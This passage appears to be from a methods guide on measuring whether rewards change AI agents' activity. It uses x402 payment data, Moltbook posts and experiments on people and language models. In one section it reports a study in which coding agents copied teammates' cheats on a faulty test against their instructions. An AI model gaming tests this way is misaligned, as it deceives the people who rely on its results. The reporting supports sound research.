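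Ling and colleagues note that the fleets of wallets behind much of the traffic also shut down within days of the fee, but they do not try to separate the two effects. If the operators stopped because of the fee, the shutdown was how the incentive took effect. If their campaigns were due to end with the year anyway, the fee may have had little influence. The first of January is a natural end date for a budget or a contract, so a coincidence is more plausible than it would be on an ordinary day.

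By a rough calculation, 92% of the decline in total payments from December to January came from a drop in the number of active wallets. The logarithm of total payments fell by 1.27, of which the drop in the number of payers accounts for 1.17 and the drop in payments per payer for 0.10. Most agents still paying in January apparently did not pay much less often, although the averages could hide offsetting changes. If the fee caused the decline, it did so mainly by leading operators to switch wallets off.

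Ling and colleagues contrast these breaks with version 2 of the x402 protocol, announced on 11 December 2025, which had no visible effect on the number of payments. This fits the idea that operators respond more to costs and rewards than to new features. The comparison is weak, however, because the release came three days after one large break and three weeks before another, so a moderate effect would have been hard to see. Software also takes time to adopt a new version, and Coinbase's own payment tool for AI models did not support version 2 until February.

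### Fewer payers, each paying more

The number of payments grew enormously in late 2025 while the number of payers shrank.

| Month | Distinct payers | Payments per payer | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 175,234 | 23 | about 4.0 million |
| November 2025 | 118,764 | 541 | 64.3 million |
| December 2025 | 46,791 | 920 | 43.0 million |
| January 2026 | 14,581 | 832 | about 12.1 million |

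From October to November, x402 payments increased sixteenfold while the number of payers fell by a third. If ordinary customers had driven the growth, the number of payers should have risen too. Ling and colleagues conclude that a few operators' campaigns drove it, and the concentration of payments supports them. On a scale from 0 (every payer makes the same number of payments) to 1 (one payer makes them all), concentration was 0.99 in the last quarter of 2025 and stayed at or above 0.93 in the next two quarters.

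They also describe the growth as more payments per existing payer, but the monthly averages do not show this. The 118,764 wallets in November may not all have been among the 175,234 in October. In the full census, 73% of payers were active on only one day, so many October wallets probably minted a few tokens and never returned. New wallets that paid thousands of times a day could then have raised the average on their own. Three wallets made 27.1 million payments in November, and without them the month's average would have been about 313 payments per wallet instead of 541.

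An analyst could use the ledger to check whether the wallets that paid in October became more active in November, as with the Moltbook accounts that posted before minting began.

### Operators, wallets and agents

The large break in the three self-paying wallets' activity was not any agent's response to a reward. All three made their last payment within the same two seconds on 28 November. Independent agents would not all stop paying at the same instant, so a single operator or program almost certainly controlled the wallets, and the break marks when somebody turned something off.

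The operators may have had an incentive to manufacture the payments, but it has no known start date. Public websites rank x402 services by the number of completed transactions, and the promoters of several cryptocurrency tokens cite payment volume as a sign of success. Because payments were nearly free, operators could improve their ranking at little cost. An interrupted time series cannot test whether this incentive explains the payments, because the method requires an incentive that begins, ends or changes at a known time.

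The census, like other x402 records, cannot show which wallets belonged to AI agents, and registering a wallet as an agent would not settle the matter. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 entries in ERC-8004, a public registry that gives agents an identity on a blockchain. Most entries were placeholders, and only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description file and a live service that others could contact.

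## Comparing rewarded agents with unrewarded ones

An interrupted time series compares an agent's activity with its own past, so it gives the wrong answer if the whole forum gets busier on the day a reward starts. An analyst can use unrewarded agents active in the same period to estimate how much of the rise has nothing to do with the reward.

Researchers usually define the effect of a reward in terms of potential outcomes, a framework Rubin developed in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974). An agent's potential outcomes for a given day are Y(1), the number of actions it would take with the reward, and Y(0), the number it would take without it. The effect on that agent is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes happens, so no log contains both. An analyst can still estimate the average effect among the rewarded agents by calculating their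 average Y(1) from their logs, but has to use other agents to estimate their average Y(0).

### Subtracting the change among unrewarded agents

Suppose a forum starts to pay some of its agents, and their average number of actions a day changes as follows.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded agents | 40 | 56 | +16 |
| Unrewarded agents | 38 | 46 | +8 |
| Gap between the groups | 2 | 10 | +8 |

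A before-and-after comparison attributes all 16 extra actions to the reward, although unrewarded agents also became more active. Comparing the two groups after the reward gives 10, although the rewarded agents were already 2 actions ahead. Difference-in-differences avoids both errors by subtracting one change from the other:

effect = (56 − 40) − (46 − 38) = 8 actions a day

The best-known application is Card and Krueger's *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994). New Jersey raised its minimum wage in April 1992, and neighboring Pennsylvania did not. Average employment in the New Jersey fast-food restaurants they surveyed rose only slightly, by about 0.6 full-time jobs. In eastern Pennsylvania it fell by about 2.2, so the estimated effect was a gain of about 2.8 jobs per restaurant.

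The extra comparison adds noise because the estimate combines four averages. If each has a standard error of 2 actions a day and the errors are independent, the result has a standard error of 4, so an effect of 8 is only just significant. When ownership is known, the analyst should calculate the standard error across operators, because accounts run by the same operator are not independent.

### Counts and ratios

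The rewarded agents' activity grew by a factor of 56/40 = 1.40, and the unrewarded agents' by 46/38 = 1.21. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.16, an effect of about 16%. Dividing the 8 extra actions by the original 40 would give 20%, which is too high because the rewarded agents' activity would have grown beyond 40 actions even without the reward.

The choice between comparing counts and comparing ratios matters much more when the two groups start from different levels. Suppose the rewarded agents go from 400 actions a day to 520, and the unrewarded ones from 40 to 60. The reward added 100 actions a day if we compare counts (120 − 20), but reduced activity by 13% if we compare ratios (1.3/1.5 ≈ 0.87). Comparing counts assumes that without the reward both groups would have gained the same number of actions, while comparing ratios assumes that they would have grown by the same percentage.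 Both assumptions can hold only if the groups start at the same level or if neither group's activity would have changed without the reward.

The analyst should choose between comparing ratios and comparing counts before seeing the result, based on what causes the growth shared by all agents. Ratios are more suitable if a busier forum brings every agent 50% more replies to answer, and counts are more suitable if the forum gives every agent one new daily task. The choice matters less when the unrewarded agents have a similar baseline to the rewarded ones.

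Many agents do nothing on some days, and zero has no logarithm. Some analysts add 1 to every count before taking logarithms, but the result then depends on whether they count per hour or per day. Taking the ratio of group averages avoids the problem.

### Parallel trends

Difference-in-differences assumes that without the reward, both groups would have changed by the same amount, or by the same percentage if the analyst uses ratios. Analysts usually check this parallel trends assumption by looking at the period before the reward. If the gap between the groups stayed constant, they treat the assumption as plausible.

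A flat gap before the reward began is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the assumption, which concerns what the rewarded agents would have done afterward without the reward. Nobody can observe that. For example, their operators might have planned to install a new model the same week the reward began, which could have changed the agents' behavior anyway.

The check can also miss a trend that was already there. Suppose the rewarded agents' daily action counts were rising by 0.2 a day relative to the others', both before and after the reward. With two weeks of data before the reward and ten agents in each group, each averaging around 40 randomly timed actions a day, the estimated difference in slope has a standard error of about 0.19. A test at the 5% level would detect the trend only about one time in five. But if the analyst compares those two weeks with the following 30 days, the trend alone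 produces a gap of 4.4 actions a day, more than half of the effect in the example. Roth's *Pretest with Caution* (2022) shows that this is a real danger in published economics, and that reporting only the results that pass the check can make the bias worse.

The review *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) discusses a more informative approach, calculating how badly the assumption would have to fail to overturn the result. Readers can then judge whether a failure that large is believable. In the example, the effect disappears only if the rewarded agents would have gained 16 actions a day without the reward, twice as many as the unrewarded agents gained.

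### Rewards that arrive in stages

Platforms often introduce a reward to one group of agents at a time. Suppose group A gets the reward in month 2 and group B in month 3, their response grows with time, and both groups would have stayed at 40 actions a day without it.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 50 | 65 |
| Group B | 40 | 40 | 50 |

From month 1 to month 2, group A gains 10 actions a day and group B gains none, which correctly gives an effect of 10. From month 2 to month 3, group B gains 10 and group A gains 15. An analyst who uses group A as the comparison group would conclude that the reward reduced group B's activity by 5 actions a day. This conclusion is wrong because group A already has the reward, so its activity doesn't show what happens without it.

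Standard software makes this mistake automatically. The usual regression, which allows each group a fixed level and each month a common change, gives an effect of 2.5 here, the average of 10 and −5. The true effects are 10, 25 and 10. Goodman-Bacon proved in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021) that the regression always averages comparisons of this kind, including the faulty ones.

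Callaway and Sant'Anna's *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2021) describes a remedy, which is to compare each group only with agents that have not yet received the reward or never will, and then average the results. In the example, this leaves no valid comparison for month 3, because everyone has the reward by then. A platform that wants to measure the effect over several months has to leave some agents without the reward.

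### A comparison for a single agent or platform

When only one agent or platform gets the reward, there may be no single unrewarded one with similar activity. Synthetic control instead uses a weighted average of several as the comparison. Suppose a forum with 50 posts an hour introduces a reward. Two other forums have 40 and 70 posts an hour, so weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give an average of 50. If those two later reach 43 and 79, the same weights give 55. If the rewarded forum reaches 63, the estimated effect is 8 posts an hour.

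The weights have to reproduce the rewarded forum's whole history before the reward, including its busy and quiet weeks, not just its average. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller applied the method to California's 1988 tobacco control program. They combined other states into a synthetic California and estimated that by 2000 the program had reduced annual cigarette sales by about 26 packs per person. In a placebo test on the 38 other states, none stood out as much as California, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or about 0.026.

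The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the method cannot match a unit that is more extreme than all the others. For this reason, the huge lnpay cluster on x402 probably has no usable counterpart. Any agent on Moltbook could mint tokens, so the comparison would have to come from other forums, where the agents and rules may be quite different.

### Assigning the reward at random

The strongest design is to assign the reward by lottery. The two groups then differ only by chance, in what the log records and what it omits, such as the model or the operator's plans, so the analyst doesn't have to assume parallel trends. On a real forum, though, agents usually earn rewards by being active. Feng and colleagues measured how much of each Moltbook agent's output came after its most upvoted post, but they had no comparison group.

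Random assignment also makes the significance test more trustworthy. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 agents out of 20. The analyst can calculate the effect for each and count how many are at least as large as the real one. Each of these assignments was as likely as the one that took place, which was not true of the placebo dates for x402.

A platform that wants to reward every agent eventually can randomize when each agent's rewards begin. An analyst who has only one agent can switch its reward on and off on randomly chosen days, although earlier rewards may still affect an agent that keeps memories. Excluding the first days after each switch from the analysis reduces this problem.

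Randomization removes bias but not noise. Suppose the change in each agent's average daily activity from one month to the next has a standard deviation of 20 actions. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 8 actions a day, the experiment needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20²/8², or 98 agents in each group.

### Two field experiments on people

Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, tested whether an upvote makes people more active on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. From June to October 2022, they randomly assigned new questions to receive zero, one or two upvotes. They aimed for 33,600 users but could analyze only 22,856, mainly because many of the questions were later deleted.

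| Within four weeks | No upvote | One or two upvotes | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked another question | 27.1% | 28.8% | 6.3% |
| Answered someone else's question | 16.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% |

A second upvote had no detectable additional effect. After twelve weeks, the effect on asking had faded to an insignificant 1.1%, while the effect on answering was still 6.4%. These responses are small, since an increase of 1.7 percentage points means one more returning questioner for every 59 people who received an upvote.

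Deletions removed 32.8% of the control group but only 28.5% of the group with two upvotes, which weakens the result somewhat because the remaining users may not be comparable. Wachs and colleagues calculated how far this could distort the effects in the worst case. They describe the effects as robust, but the worst-case ranges for the two outcomes in the table include zero (−1.3 to 2.8 percentage points for asking and −1.2 to 2.9 for answering). The ranges stay above zero for users who received exactly one upvote.

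The groups also differed at baseline, when 20.7% of the control questions already had an answer, compared with about 14% of the upvoted ones. Deletions do not explain this gap, because even if every extra deleted question in the control group had been unanswered, restoring those questions would lower the control figure only to about 20%. The script may have recorded the baseline at different times for different groups. However, the users' histories were similar, and the effects remained among people whose questions had no answer at baseline, so the imbalance probably does not account for the whole result.

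An upvote also moves a question up the site's rankings. Upvotes raised the chance of getting a new answer by 8.9 percentage points, from 55.8%. Wachs and colleagues estimate that these answers explain at most about 20% of the effect on asking and 65% of the effect on answering, although the second figure is very uncertain. This indirect effect could matter more for agents. An agent that replies to every comment would become more active whenever an upvote attracted comments, even if upvotes did not influence its choices.

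The second experiment, *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), found no increase in activity. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave $1 symbolic awards to relatively inexperienced Reddit users from accounts that looked like either a person or a bot. Each award came with a short message praising the recipient's logic, empathy or morals, or explaining that they had won a lottery. The eight combinations of account and message, plus a control group, made nine conditions, with 2,442 observations in total.

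The researchers combined randomization with difference-in-differences. They calculated how much each user's activity changed from the week before the award to the 12 hours after it, using comparable measures, and compared these changes between groups. None of the eight kinds of award increased the number or total length of people's posts and comments.

Lottery awards from the bot appeared to reduce both the number and the length of recipients' contributions. The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen recipient had a larger change in number of contributions than a randomly chosen control user only about 45% of the time, against 50% if the award had no effect. The p-values were 0.027 for number and 0.009 for length. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for multiple comparisons but reported uncorrected values. Multiplying the smaller p-value by eight, the number of award types, gives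 0.072, so the reductions may well be due to chance.

Recipients who had sent a thank-you message also showed signs of a positive effect, but this comparison loses the benefit of randomization. People who write back are probably more active in general, and the control group had no award to reply to, so its equivalent members can't be identified. Analyzing only the agents that visibly acknowledged a reward would be the same mistake.

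### Promising rewards to language models

AI agents are easier to experiment on than people because an experimenter can run the same model on the same task with and without a reward. This comes close to observing both potential outcomes, but the model's output also varies randomly between runs. Several studies have made this comparison, but with promises in the prompt instead of actual payments.

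Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, gave 1,305 tasks to five models, which are now quite old. They added a promise of $1,000 for success, a warning about losing money, or nothing, and measured the average answer length in tokens.

| Model | No promise | $1,000 reward | Loss of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 512 | 461 (−10%) | 598 (+17%) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 504 | 501 (−1%) | 538 (+7%) |
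| Llama 3.1 8B | 527 | 455 (−14%) | 484 (−8%) |
| Mistral 7B | 452 | 440 (−3%) | 470 (+4%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 761 | 830 (+9%) | 845 (+11%) |

The promised reward significantly shortened the answers of three models, lengthened those of Gemini and had no clear effect on GPT-4o Mini. An observer who expects a reward to increase output would therefore be wrong about most of these models. Averaging across models would also hide much of the effect.

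The reward had a more consistent effect on which task a model chose. When Nahum and colleagues offered two tasks and attached the $1,000 to one of them, the models picked the rewarded task 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% without a reward. An agent with several possible tasks might likewise move its activity from one to another without becoming busier. A log would show this only if it recorded where each action took place.

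Newer models have shown little response to promised money. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight short tasks, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus, 20 times each. Accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised $0.50 per correct answer and 68.1% when it said there was no payment. A model can write a longer or shorter chain of reasoning before it answers, and the answers in the table above did change in length. *Artificial Effort* therefore goes too far in arguing that language models have no effort to adjust because the wording of a prompt does not alter the underlying computation. Belotti and colleagues recorded token use but published it only for the neutral prompt, so their published results cannot show whether promised payment changed it.

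*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) reports the most relevant metadata. The experiment ran 60 tasks, including scheduling and planning, under each of four conditions, for 240 runs. Half the runs included a message that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. Separately, half used a fixed small model with one attempt, while the other half sent valuable tasks to a larger model with more room to reason and allowed a retry after a failure.

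| Setup | Message | Success | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, one attempt | Neutral | 90.0% | 823 | 7.3 |
| Small model, one attempt | Bonus and job threat | 86.7% | 879 | 7.2 |
| Larger model for valuable tasks, retry | Neutral | 100% | 1,103 | 10.6 |
| Larger model for valuable tasks, retry | Bonus and job threat | 100% | 1,062 | 10.1 |

The message promising a reward raised token use by 7% in one setup and lowered it by 4% in the other. Su reports no significance test for tokens, but the change in direction suggests noise. The message's effect on success was not significant (p = 0.62). Changing the model and settings increased token use by 34% and time by 45%. On this evidence, a jump in an agent's token use after a reward is more likely to come from an operator changing the setup than from the agent responding to the promise.

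All of these tests used short, separate tasks, so they cannot show whether a reward would make an agent act more often or at different times. No published experiment appears to have given a lasting reward to a random group of continuously running agents and recorded their activity over days or weeks. An isolated copy of Moltbook, like the one Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built to study heartbeats, would be a suitable place for such an experiment.

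### When unrewarded agents respond too

Every comparison so far has assumed that the reward affects only the agents that receive it. If unrewarded agents copy rewarded ones, an effect called spillover, their activity no longer shows what would have happened without the reward. In the first example, unrewarded agents rose from 38 actions a day to 46. If 3 of those 8 extra actions came from copying, the common growth was only 5. The effect on the rewarded agents was then 11 actions a day, 3 more than the comparison estimated.

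Language-model agents can readily copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code for problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests. In most experiments, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code, often with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

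When the records came from live teammates, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of that gap may come from the problems themselves, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid therefore also wrote records in advance, varying only the number of accepted cheats. The effect depended on the model. Going from no accepted cheats to one raised cheating from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view, and reported the faulty test every time.

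If an experimenter offers only half of a team a bonus for passing the tests, a few rewarded agents may cheat and the rest of the team may copy them. Both halves would then cheat at nearly the same rate, and comparing them would show almost no effect even though the bonus had changed the whole team's behavior. Vaid identified cheating by examining the code, so the study does not show whether agents also copy the timing or volume of one another's activity. Agents that read each other's posts on a forum could plausibly do so.

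Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. For example, suppose a study estimates the effect of Coinbase's January 2026 fee by using x402 payments that other intermediaries settled as the comparison group. If each side handles 100 payments a day and operators move 20 of them away from Coinbase to avoid the fee, Coinbase falls to 80 and the others rise to 120. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of −40, although Coinbase lost only 20 payments and the total did not change.

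### Randomizing whole groups

The usual remedy is to assign the reward to whole clusters of agents that can influence one another, such as all the agents of one operator or all the members of one community. Copying within a cluster then counts as part of the reward's effect, and the unrewarded clusters remain a valid comparison as long as different clusters have little influence on one another.

Vaid's largest experiment used 12 separate networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent could see the code of six neighbors. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. In networks where the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% at the end. Because each condition applied to a whole network, the comparison has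 only 12 independent units, despite involving thousands of agents.

This loss of independent units is the main drawback of clustering. Clustering multiplies the required number of agents by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of agents per cluster and ρ is the correlation between the changes of agents in the same cluster. The earlier calculation gave 98 agents per group. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and each group needs about 186 agents, or 19 clusters. With a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible if one operator configures all ten agents, each group needs 54 clusters.

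An experimenter can also measure the spillover by rewarding only half the agents in some communities and none in others. Suppose all agents start at the same level, and afterwards the rewarded ones average 56 actions a day, their unrewarded neighbors 46, and agents in communities without any reward 43. The neighbors' extra 3 actions are the spillover. Comparing rewarded agents with their neighbors would give an effect of 10, while comparing them with agents in the communities without rewards gives 13. On Moltbook, even 13 might be too low, because agents can read and post in any community, so some agents in the communities without rewards would also copy the rewarded ones.

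## Rewards that arrive during a burst of activity

Unlike rewards that an experimenter assigns at random, most rewards on real platforms depend on what the agent is doing. An agent earns upvotes by posting, revenue by selling and bonuses by finishing tasks, so rewards tend to arrive when it is already busy. Busy periods usually last a while, so the agent is likely to stay busy afterward, and this continued activity can look like an effect of the reward.

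Suppose half of an agent's hours are busy, with 10 posts each, and half are quiet, with 2. Each hour has an 80% chance of being followed by one of the same kind. Every post has the same small chance of an upvote, and upvotes don't influence the agent. Busy hours contain five of every six posts, so they earn five of every six upvotes. The hour following one with an upvoted post then averages 7.6 posts, compared with 6 for all hours. An analyst would find a 27% increase that the upvotes did not cause.

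### Timestamps where nothing happened

In *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) measured how much of an apparent effect can arise this way. They studied people in a commercial panel who had agreed to share their web activity. The panel records page visits, Google searches and answers from four AI assistants (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude), all timestamped by the same clock. The main data cover the United States and Britain from July to September 2026. Both researchers work for the company Scrunch AI, and they withhold the panel's size as commercially sensitive.

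The study tested whether people search more after an AI answer. Someone planning a trip may read hotel pages, ask a chatbot about neighborhoods, and then run several searches, many of which they would have run without the chatbot. The study therefore looked at answers that followed at least five page views in half an hour, with no other AI answer in the previous hour. Only 4.5% of answers met these conditions. In the half hour after these answers, people searched 4.4 times as much as at ordinary moments.

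Iannelli and Ai then picked moments when no AI answer had arrived, which they call inert timestamps. Each came from the same person, month and six-hour block of the day as a real answer, and followed a similar amount of browsing and a similar recent change in activity. Placebo dates test other days on the calendar, while inert timestamps also copy the activity that leads up to an event. An inert timestamp cannot cause anything, yet people searched 3.6 times as much as usual in the half hour after one. The share of the apparent effect that inert timestamps reproduce is

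(3.6 − 1) / (4.4 − 1) = 76%

The 95% interval is 64% to 88%. The researchers registered this analysis before they saw the outcomes. A second registered test confirmed that recent activity was responsible. With a simpler form of matching, inert timestamps reproduced 67% of the excess at busy moments and none of it when the person had not been browsing.

Comparing each person's searches before and after the answer gives the opposite error. People searched even more in the half hour before an answer than in the half hour after it, so AI answers appear to cut searching by about half. About four-fifths of that drop also appeared around inert timestamps.

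The problem also occurs with events other than AI answers. Across 16 kinds of event, including shopping visits and webmail, inert timestamps reproduced between 16% and 76% of the excess. In public logs of Wikipedia talk-page edits and film tags on MovieLens, they reproduced 113% and 121%, which means that slightly less activity followed the real events than the inert timestamps.

### Matching on the past month or the past hour

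Researchers often try to solve this problem by comparing people who received a reward with similar people who did not. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) examined 11 million Reddit posts and found that users who received positive feedback posted 2% more per day than matched users. A small difference in how busy the two groups were at the time could produce a gap of that size.

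Iannelli and Ai tested this approach by matching each AI answer to other panel members at the same time of day who had browsed, searched and used AI about as much over the previous 30 days. Inert timestamps still reproduced 75% of the excess (62% to 92%). People with similar activity over a month may not be equally active at a given moment.

Comparing each answer with other moments in the same person's record worked better, provided that the person was similarly busy at those moments.

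| Comparison moments | Extra searches per hour after a real answer | Share that inert timestamps reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moments | 2.87 | 75% |
| Moments after recent browsing | 1.05 | 31% |
| Moments with a similar recent history | 0.79 | 7% |

For the last row, the researchers matched on browsing over the previous 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes, recent searches, and the time since the last page view. Most of the apparent effect disappeared, and the remaining 0.79 searches per hour may not be caused by the answers. The interval around the 7% runs from −34% to 34%. In a simulation, about half of the excess left after such matching came from differences in recent history that the matching had missed.

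The researchers also tested whether a placebo audit, in which an analyst runs inert timestamps through the matched comparison, could show that the matching works. They simulated events that had no effect but whose timing depended strongly on details the matching ignored, such as recent searches. The matched comparison still showed an effect. A single realistic audit never detected this error because its results were too imprecise. Audits detected it only with coarser matching and 50 to 200 times as many inert timestamps as real events, and even then not reliably for every kind of event. The simulation was deliberately harsh, and the matching error was small when the researchers used timing rules fitted to the real AI answers, but no audit they ran could confirm that the comparison was unbiased.

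Few researchers check for the problem. Iannelli and Ai found 104 recent academic studies that measured behavior after an event. In 16 of them, the event was a user's own action. Fifteen of those 16 described the result as causal, and only one reported a placebo test.

### From people to agents

The 76% applies to people who search the web, and no comparable figure exists for AI agents. The mechanism requires only that activity comes in bursts and that rewards depend on that activity. Both are common on Moltbook. Among the 100 busiest accounts that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, 26% of the intervals between actions were shorter than a second, with idle periods between the bursts. Feedback can also arrive quickly. When a post received comments, the median wait for the first was 55 seconds. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) estimates that 9.4% of messages on Moltbook received a reply within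 five minutes and only 9.8% within an hour. If upvotes arrive as quickly, they would reach an agent during the burst that earned them.

An agent that wakes on a schedule, called a heartbeat, cannot respond to a reward until it next wakes and sees it. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran agents on Moltbook with a heartbeat of about 20 minutes. Each agent had around 400 sessions in a week, and every session began with a check for notifications. If such an agent gets an upvote at 12:05 and next wakes at 12:20, its activity in those 15 minutes is a useful check, because the upvote cannot have caused any rise in it.

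The analyst should therefore count wakings instead of minutes, and compare those at which the agent found a new upvote with those at which it found none. If the agent does the same amount of work each time it wakes, there is no burst to carry over and the false effect disappears. But a lively thread can keep an agent busy for several wakings and attract upvotes throughout, so a heartbeat alone does not remove the problem. An outside observer also has to infer the idle wakings. *Fast Response or Silence* looks for a four-hour heartbeat by checking whether actions cluster at the same point in a four-hour cycle. It uses only the longest unbroken stretch of data because the record has a gap of almost 42 hours.

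How large the false effect gets depends on how well the log shows whether the agent is in a burst. Iannelli and Ai derive a formula for it:

false effect = Δ (p₁ − p₀) q(1 − q) / (π(1 − π))

Here Δ is the number of actions that a burst adds, and q is the probability, given the log, that the agent is in a burst. The chance of a reward is p₁ during a burst, p₀ outside one and π overall. Suppose a burst adds 6 actions to the next half hour, and the chance of a reward is 20% during a burst and 5% otherwise. If the analyst cannot tell from the log whether the agent is in a burst (q = 0.5), the false effect is 2.1 actions. If the analyst can be 95% sure that it is, the false effect is 0.3. An operator who can see the agent's queue of pending tasks can therefore estimate a reward's effect much more accurately than someone who sees only the agent's public posts.

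### Moltbook agents after their most upvoted post

Feng and colleagues claim that upvotes, a form of social reward, make Moltbook agents post more, and that the effect is clearest among high-karma agents. For each agent with an upvoted post, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. They interpret a share above 50% as a sign that the reward made the agent more active. When they ranked about 45,000 agents by karma, the average share fell from about 60% at the top to about 35% near the middle, where karma was 5.

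To judge these figures, we need to know what the share would be if upvotes had no influence. Suppose an agent writes n posts and any of them is equally likely to be the most upvoted. If it is the k-th post, n − k posts follow it, so the share is (n − k)/n. Averaging over every k from 1 to n gives

expected share = (n − 1) / (2n)

This is 33% for an agent with three posts and 43% for one with seven, the average number in the dataset. It approaches 50% only for agents with very many posts. The 35% is therefore about what three or four posts per agent would produce with no effect.

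The 60% is higher than this formula can give, so the high-karma agents' top posts must have come early in their sequence of posts. This could happen without the agents reacting to upvotes. If an agent posts at a constant rate and its most upvoted post comes 40% of the way through its time on the forum, 60% of its posts will follow. Early posts on Moltbook had more time to collect votes before the record ended, and probably had more agents to vote on them, because the number of active authors fell sharply after the first two weeks.

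Feng and colleagues also date the reward to when the agent published the post, before anyone could have voted on it. If an agent publishes five posts in one burst and the first becomes its most popular, the other four count as a response to upvotes that may not have existed yet. Their finding that agents' posts drift away from the agents' stated personas depends on the same dating.

Another problem is that the published definition doesn't specify which post counts when an agent's top posts are tied. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, so many agents' top posts may have had only one or two. For an agent with seven posts that each have one upvote, its share is 86% if the software selects the earliest post and 0% if it selects the latest.

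A fairer test would shuffle the scores among each agent's posts many times and recalculate the share each time. The real share would be evidence of an effect only if it were clearly higher than the shuffled ones. Dividing each score by that day's average before shuffling would reduce the advantage of early posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) used such a shuffle to test whether a Moltbook agent's next ten posts resembled its most popular recent posts more than its least popular ones. The results were almost the same with real and shuffled scores, so the agents did not seem to adapt their content to votes. The test did not cover how often they posted.

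Upvotes may still affect posting, but the share of posts after the peak cannot be used to determine whether they do.

### Dating a reward by the first success

An analyst could avoid choosing a peak by using each agent's first upvote, but this creates a different false increase. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) identified this false increase in a study of whether scientists write more papers after they start using AI. The study dated each scientist's start to the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts as AI-assisted.

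The same reasoning applies to upvotes. Suppose an agent makes an average of 10 posts a day at random times, and each post has a 20% chance of an upvote. The days before its first upvote contain only posts that failed to get one, and such posts average 8 a day. Later days include posts with and without upvotes, so they average 10. Activity appears to rise by 25%, although the agent has not changed. In general, if the agent averages μ posts a day and each has probability p of an upvote, the average is μ(1 − p) before the first upvote and μ afterward, so the false effect on a logarithmic scale is −ln(1 − p). Every earlier day has the same average, so the trend before the upvote is flat and checking it would not reveal the problem.

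Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 scientists whose output never changed. With this dating rule, a standard test found a significant increase 99.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% when the researchers chose the dates at random. They also replicated the original analysis on real papers and found an average effect of 0.36 on the logarithmic scale. When they instead flagged papers that contained ordinary words such as "data" or "find", the average effect was 0.37.

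In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) defend their original study. They accept that the false effect exists but argue that a similar placebo result does not prove that AI had no effect. Productive scientists are more likely to receive any kind of flag, so if AI raised productivity, a random flag would pick up part of that increase. When a random flag marked papers as often as the AI detector did, the detector's estimate was still 0.12 higher (0.07 to 0.17).

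Kusumegi and colleagues also used separate periods to identify AI adopters and to measure their output. They used 2023 data to identify scientists who had adopted AI, then compared those scientists' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output was 17% higher in 2024, while the same procedure on data from before ChatGPT found a change of about −1%. The comparison has no control group, and they do not claim that AI caused the increase. An analyst could use the same approach for agents by identifying those that earned an upvote in March and comparing their activity in February and April.

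Their argument also affects how to interpret inert timestamps. A 76% share does not prove that AI answers have no effect, and the remaining 24% is not an estimate of that effect.

### Rewards for unusually good days

Activity can seem to fall after an agent is rewarded for an exceptional result, because extreme measurements tend to be followed by less extreme ones. This effect is called regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a student with an extremely high midterm score, who will on average do less well on the final exam without having become less able, because part of the midterm score was luck that is unlikely to repeat.

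Suppose an agent takes an average of 40 actions a day at random times, and a platform pays a bonus after its best day of the month. The best of 30 days averages about 53 actions and the next day averages 40, so the bonus appears to reduce activity by about a quarter. If an operator instead introduces a reward after an unusually slow week, the reward appears to increase activity, which would probably have recovered anyway.

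If busy days come in runs, the same record can support both mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive days, the day after the best one averages roughly 46 actions, more than an ordinary day but fewer than the day that earned the bonus. The same pattern appears in Iannelli and Ai's data, where searches after an AI answer were well above the ordinary rate but below the rate just before the answer.

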